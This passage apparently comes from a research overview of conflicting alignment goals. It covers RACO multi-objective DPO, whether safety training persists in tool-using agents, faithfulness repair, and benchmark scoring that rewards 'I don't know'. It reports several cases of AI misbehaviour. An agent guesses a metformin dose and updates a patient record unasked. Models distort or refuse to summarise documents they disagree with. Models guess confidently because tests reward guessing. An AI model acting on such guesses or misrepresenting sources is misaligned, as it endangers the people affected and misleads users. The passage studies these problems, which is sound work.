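*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RACO, a method that looks for steps of the second kind. RACO calculates a DPO update for each goal from a separate set of preference pairs. It then takes the weighted average of the updates and adds a correction that favours the goal that would otherwise gain least. An earlier version of this correction sometimes gave too much weight to the goal the developer cared about less, so RACO caps each goal's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave it.

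The researchers proved that, under standard assumptions, training approaches a point where no small change to the model improves performance on all three goals at once. A better model may still exist, but performance on at least one goal would have to get worse before training reached it.

Tests of RACO compared it with a plain weighted sum and with AMoPO, which adjusts its weights during training. The tests used five weightings of two goals, from 0.8 and 0.2 to the reverse, to draw a frontier of the trade-off between them. One test trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to write summaries of Reddit posts that were both good and faithful. These goals conflict because a summary may read better if it includes inferences that the post doesn't state. RACO gave the best frontier in both models, and its advantage was largest when the weights were most unequal.

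Another test covered helpfulness and harmlessness, using four versions of Qwen and Gemma models. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, preferred RACO in all eight comparisons with the two rival methods when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8. With equal weights, RACO won five of the eight. When harmlessness had the higher weight, RACO was slightly less harmless than the other two methods but much more helpful.

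Chen and colleagues tested the goals only in pairs, on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The method can in principle take any number of goals, but the experiments don't show how large the conflict becomes when one model is trained to be helpful, safe and faithful at once.

### Safety first, then helpfulness

Training in stages is simpler, but a later stage may undo an earlier one. For example, fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found a case where most of the effect of safety training remained after helpfulness training.

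Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks for models that act through simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the model to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without giving the new dose. Qwen-2.5-7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and updated the record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose. A second model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness. Guessing the dose scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, while asking for it scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

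Plaut trained four open models with DPO for safety, for helpfulness, for one after the other, and for both together. The share of the safety gain that lasted was

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) ÷ (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone).

For example, if these three safety scores were 2.34, 1.50 and 2.50, persistence would be 0.84 ÷ 1.00, or 84%. The actual average across the four models was also 84%. In the reverse order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived later safety training, depending on how much the training let the models change.

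Across all the training runs, models that gained more safety tended to lose more helpfulness. A straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals together still produced a model near the same line, although the data included attempts that scored well on both. A model could do well on both by, for instance, using its tools to find the missing information before acting.

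This doesn't prove that safety and helpfulness must conflict. According to both evaluators, GPT-5 scored higher than all four models on safety and higher than three of them on helpfulness. The training method or the data may have been at fault. Plaut had only 2,093 to 3,580 pairs for both goals together, compared with more than 10,000 for each goal alone. Plaut also could not rule out that safety persisted because the helpfulness training didn't work very well.

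The results also come from agents, for which being safe often means checking before acting. In conversation, being safe more often means withholding something, so helpfulness training might weaken safety more easily.

### Repairing faithfulness

Safety and helpfulness have had separate labels since the first dialogue systems, but preference data often lacks labels for faithfulness. To add such labels, Zahraei and colleagues took the pre-DPO version of Tulu-3 8B and reran DPO with 1,119 new preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply faithfully summarized a document the model disagreed with, and the rejected reply summarized it unfaithfully.

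| Measure | Original DPO | Rebuilt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries, agreeable documents | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Faithful summaries, disagreeable documents | 74.1% | 86.7% |
| FaithGap (points) | 21.6 | 10.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement came on safety topics, where preference training had done the most damage. Faithful summaries of disagreeable documents rose from 55.2% to 85.0% on these topics, but stayed at about 82% on facts and mathematics. The new pairs did little to stop the model from correcting ordinary errors.

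If the new pairs replaced the original preference data, as their small number suggests, some of the improvement may come simply from leaving that data out. Before any DPO, the same model had a gap of only 6.3 points, though in a test with a slightly different prompt. The researchers didn't test the retrained model's safety or general ability, so the retraining may have undone some of what the original training achieved.

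Telling a model to report only what the document states takes far fewer resources, but it made some models less faithful. On disagreeable documents, Llama-3.1-70B improved by 17.2 points, while Tulu-3 8B got worse by 5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 64.3% to 91.3% on mathematics, but only from 25.2% to 39.7% on documents about social bias. The instruction seems to have reduced Claude's tendency to correct mistakes more than its tendency to refuse.

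Zahraei and colleagues also adjusted Gemma-3-27B's internal activity as it wrote, which raised its faithful rate from 76% to 93% on 100 documents. The benefit collapsed when they made the adjustment about twice as strong, so its strength needs careful tuning.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

A model that is faithful to its sources still has to decide what to do when they don't contain the answer. Kalai and colleagues propose changing tests so that they don't penalise "I don't know". Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points.

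If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t).

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows what a model that is 80% sure should do.

| Required confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.80 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | 0.20 | Answer |
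| 90% | 9 | −1.00 | "I don't know" |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school examinations have used. Kalai and colleagues add to it by stating the threshold in the question, so that one model can adjust its caution to any threshold. They also want to change the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main ones still reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

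#### Objections

With a strict threshold, a model that never gives an answer can outscore a useful one. A model that answers every question and is right 85% of the time would score 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.50 at the 90% threshold. GenericBot, which responds to every question with "I don't know", would score 0. At a threshold of 0%, the useful model would win by 0.85 to 0. Testers would therefore need to report results at several thresholds, which would also show whether the model becomes more cautious when it should.

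Three possible outcomes are also too few for conversation. A reply can be vague about one detail, ask what the user meant, or get nine facts right and one wrong. Some mistakes are much worse than others. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits but argue that adding a third outcome improves on tests that allow only right and wrong. They also note that search doesn't remove the problem, since a model can still score higher by guessing when its search finds nothing.

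Better tests alone may not prevent overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that it also comes from fine-tuning and from reward models that favour long, confident replies. If so, a developer could adopt the new scoring and still train an overconfident model.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward instead. Their models give an answer and a confidence, q, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between q and the outcome. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.09 if it states 30% confidence and −0.27 if it states 90%.

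This reward needs no threshold, because users can decide how much confidence is enough. The researchers report that it improved both accuracy and calibration, whereas rewarding correct answers alone tended to make models worse calibrated and more often wrong in other subjects. But a confidence score after every claim would sound strange in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that says it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

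### Which conflicts can better data remove?

Some conflicts come from how people collected the data. Raters asked only which reply is better must weigh helpfulness against safety, and they agree more often when asked about each separately. Developers can also remove the failed answers that Anthropic's early comparisons treated as good, and rebuild preference pairs that mark faithful summaries as the worse choice. Zhan and colleagues used combined rewards to make a search model much safer without lowering its accuracy on ordinary questions.

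In all these cases, some reply would do well on every relevant goal, but the model hasn't learned to write it. The metformin request is similar, because the model can look up the dose or ask for it.

Other conflicts remain even with perfect labels. Suppose 2% of the people who ask a certain question about fireworks intend harm. If answering one of them does 9 times as much harm as answering a harmless user does good, the model should answer, since the break-even point is 10%. If it does 99 times as much, the break-even point is 1% and the model should refuse. Better data can improve the estimate of 2%, but it can't settle how many harmless users it is worth refusing to prevent one harm. Setting the limit d in Safe RLHF or the threshold t in Kalai and colleagues' tests requires the same kind of judgement, as did the three psychiatrists' ratings of replies about mental health.

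Better data and training can move the Pareto frontier outwards, but someone still has to choose a point on it. Developers usually do this when they set the weights and limits. They could leave part of the choice to users, for example by letting a doctor ask for more detail or a cautious reader ask for stricter sourcing, but users can't fairly decide how much risk other people should bear.

The three goals conflict when a user asks for a summary of a web page that gives working instructions for a weapon. A complete summary would be faithful and useful to the user but dangerous to others, so a safe one has to leave out the most important part. Training can at least teach the model to say that it has left something out, so that the user doesn't mistake the summary for a complete one.
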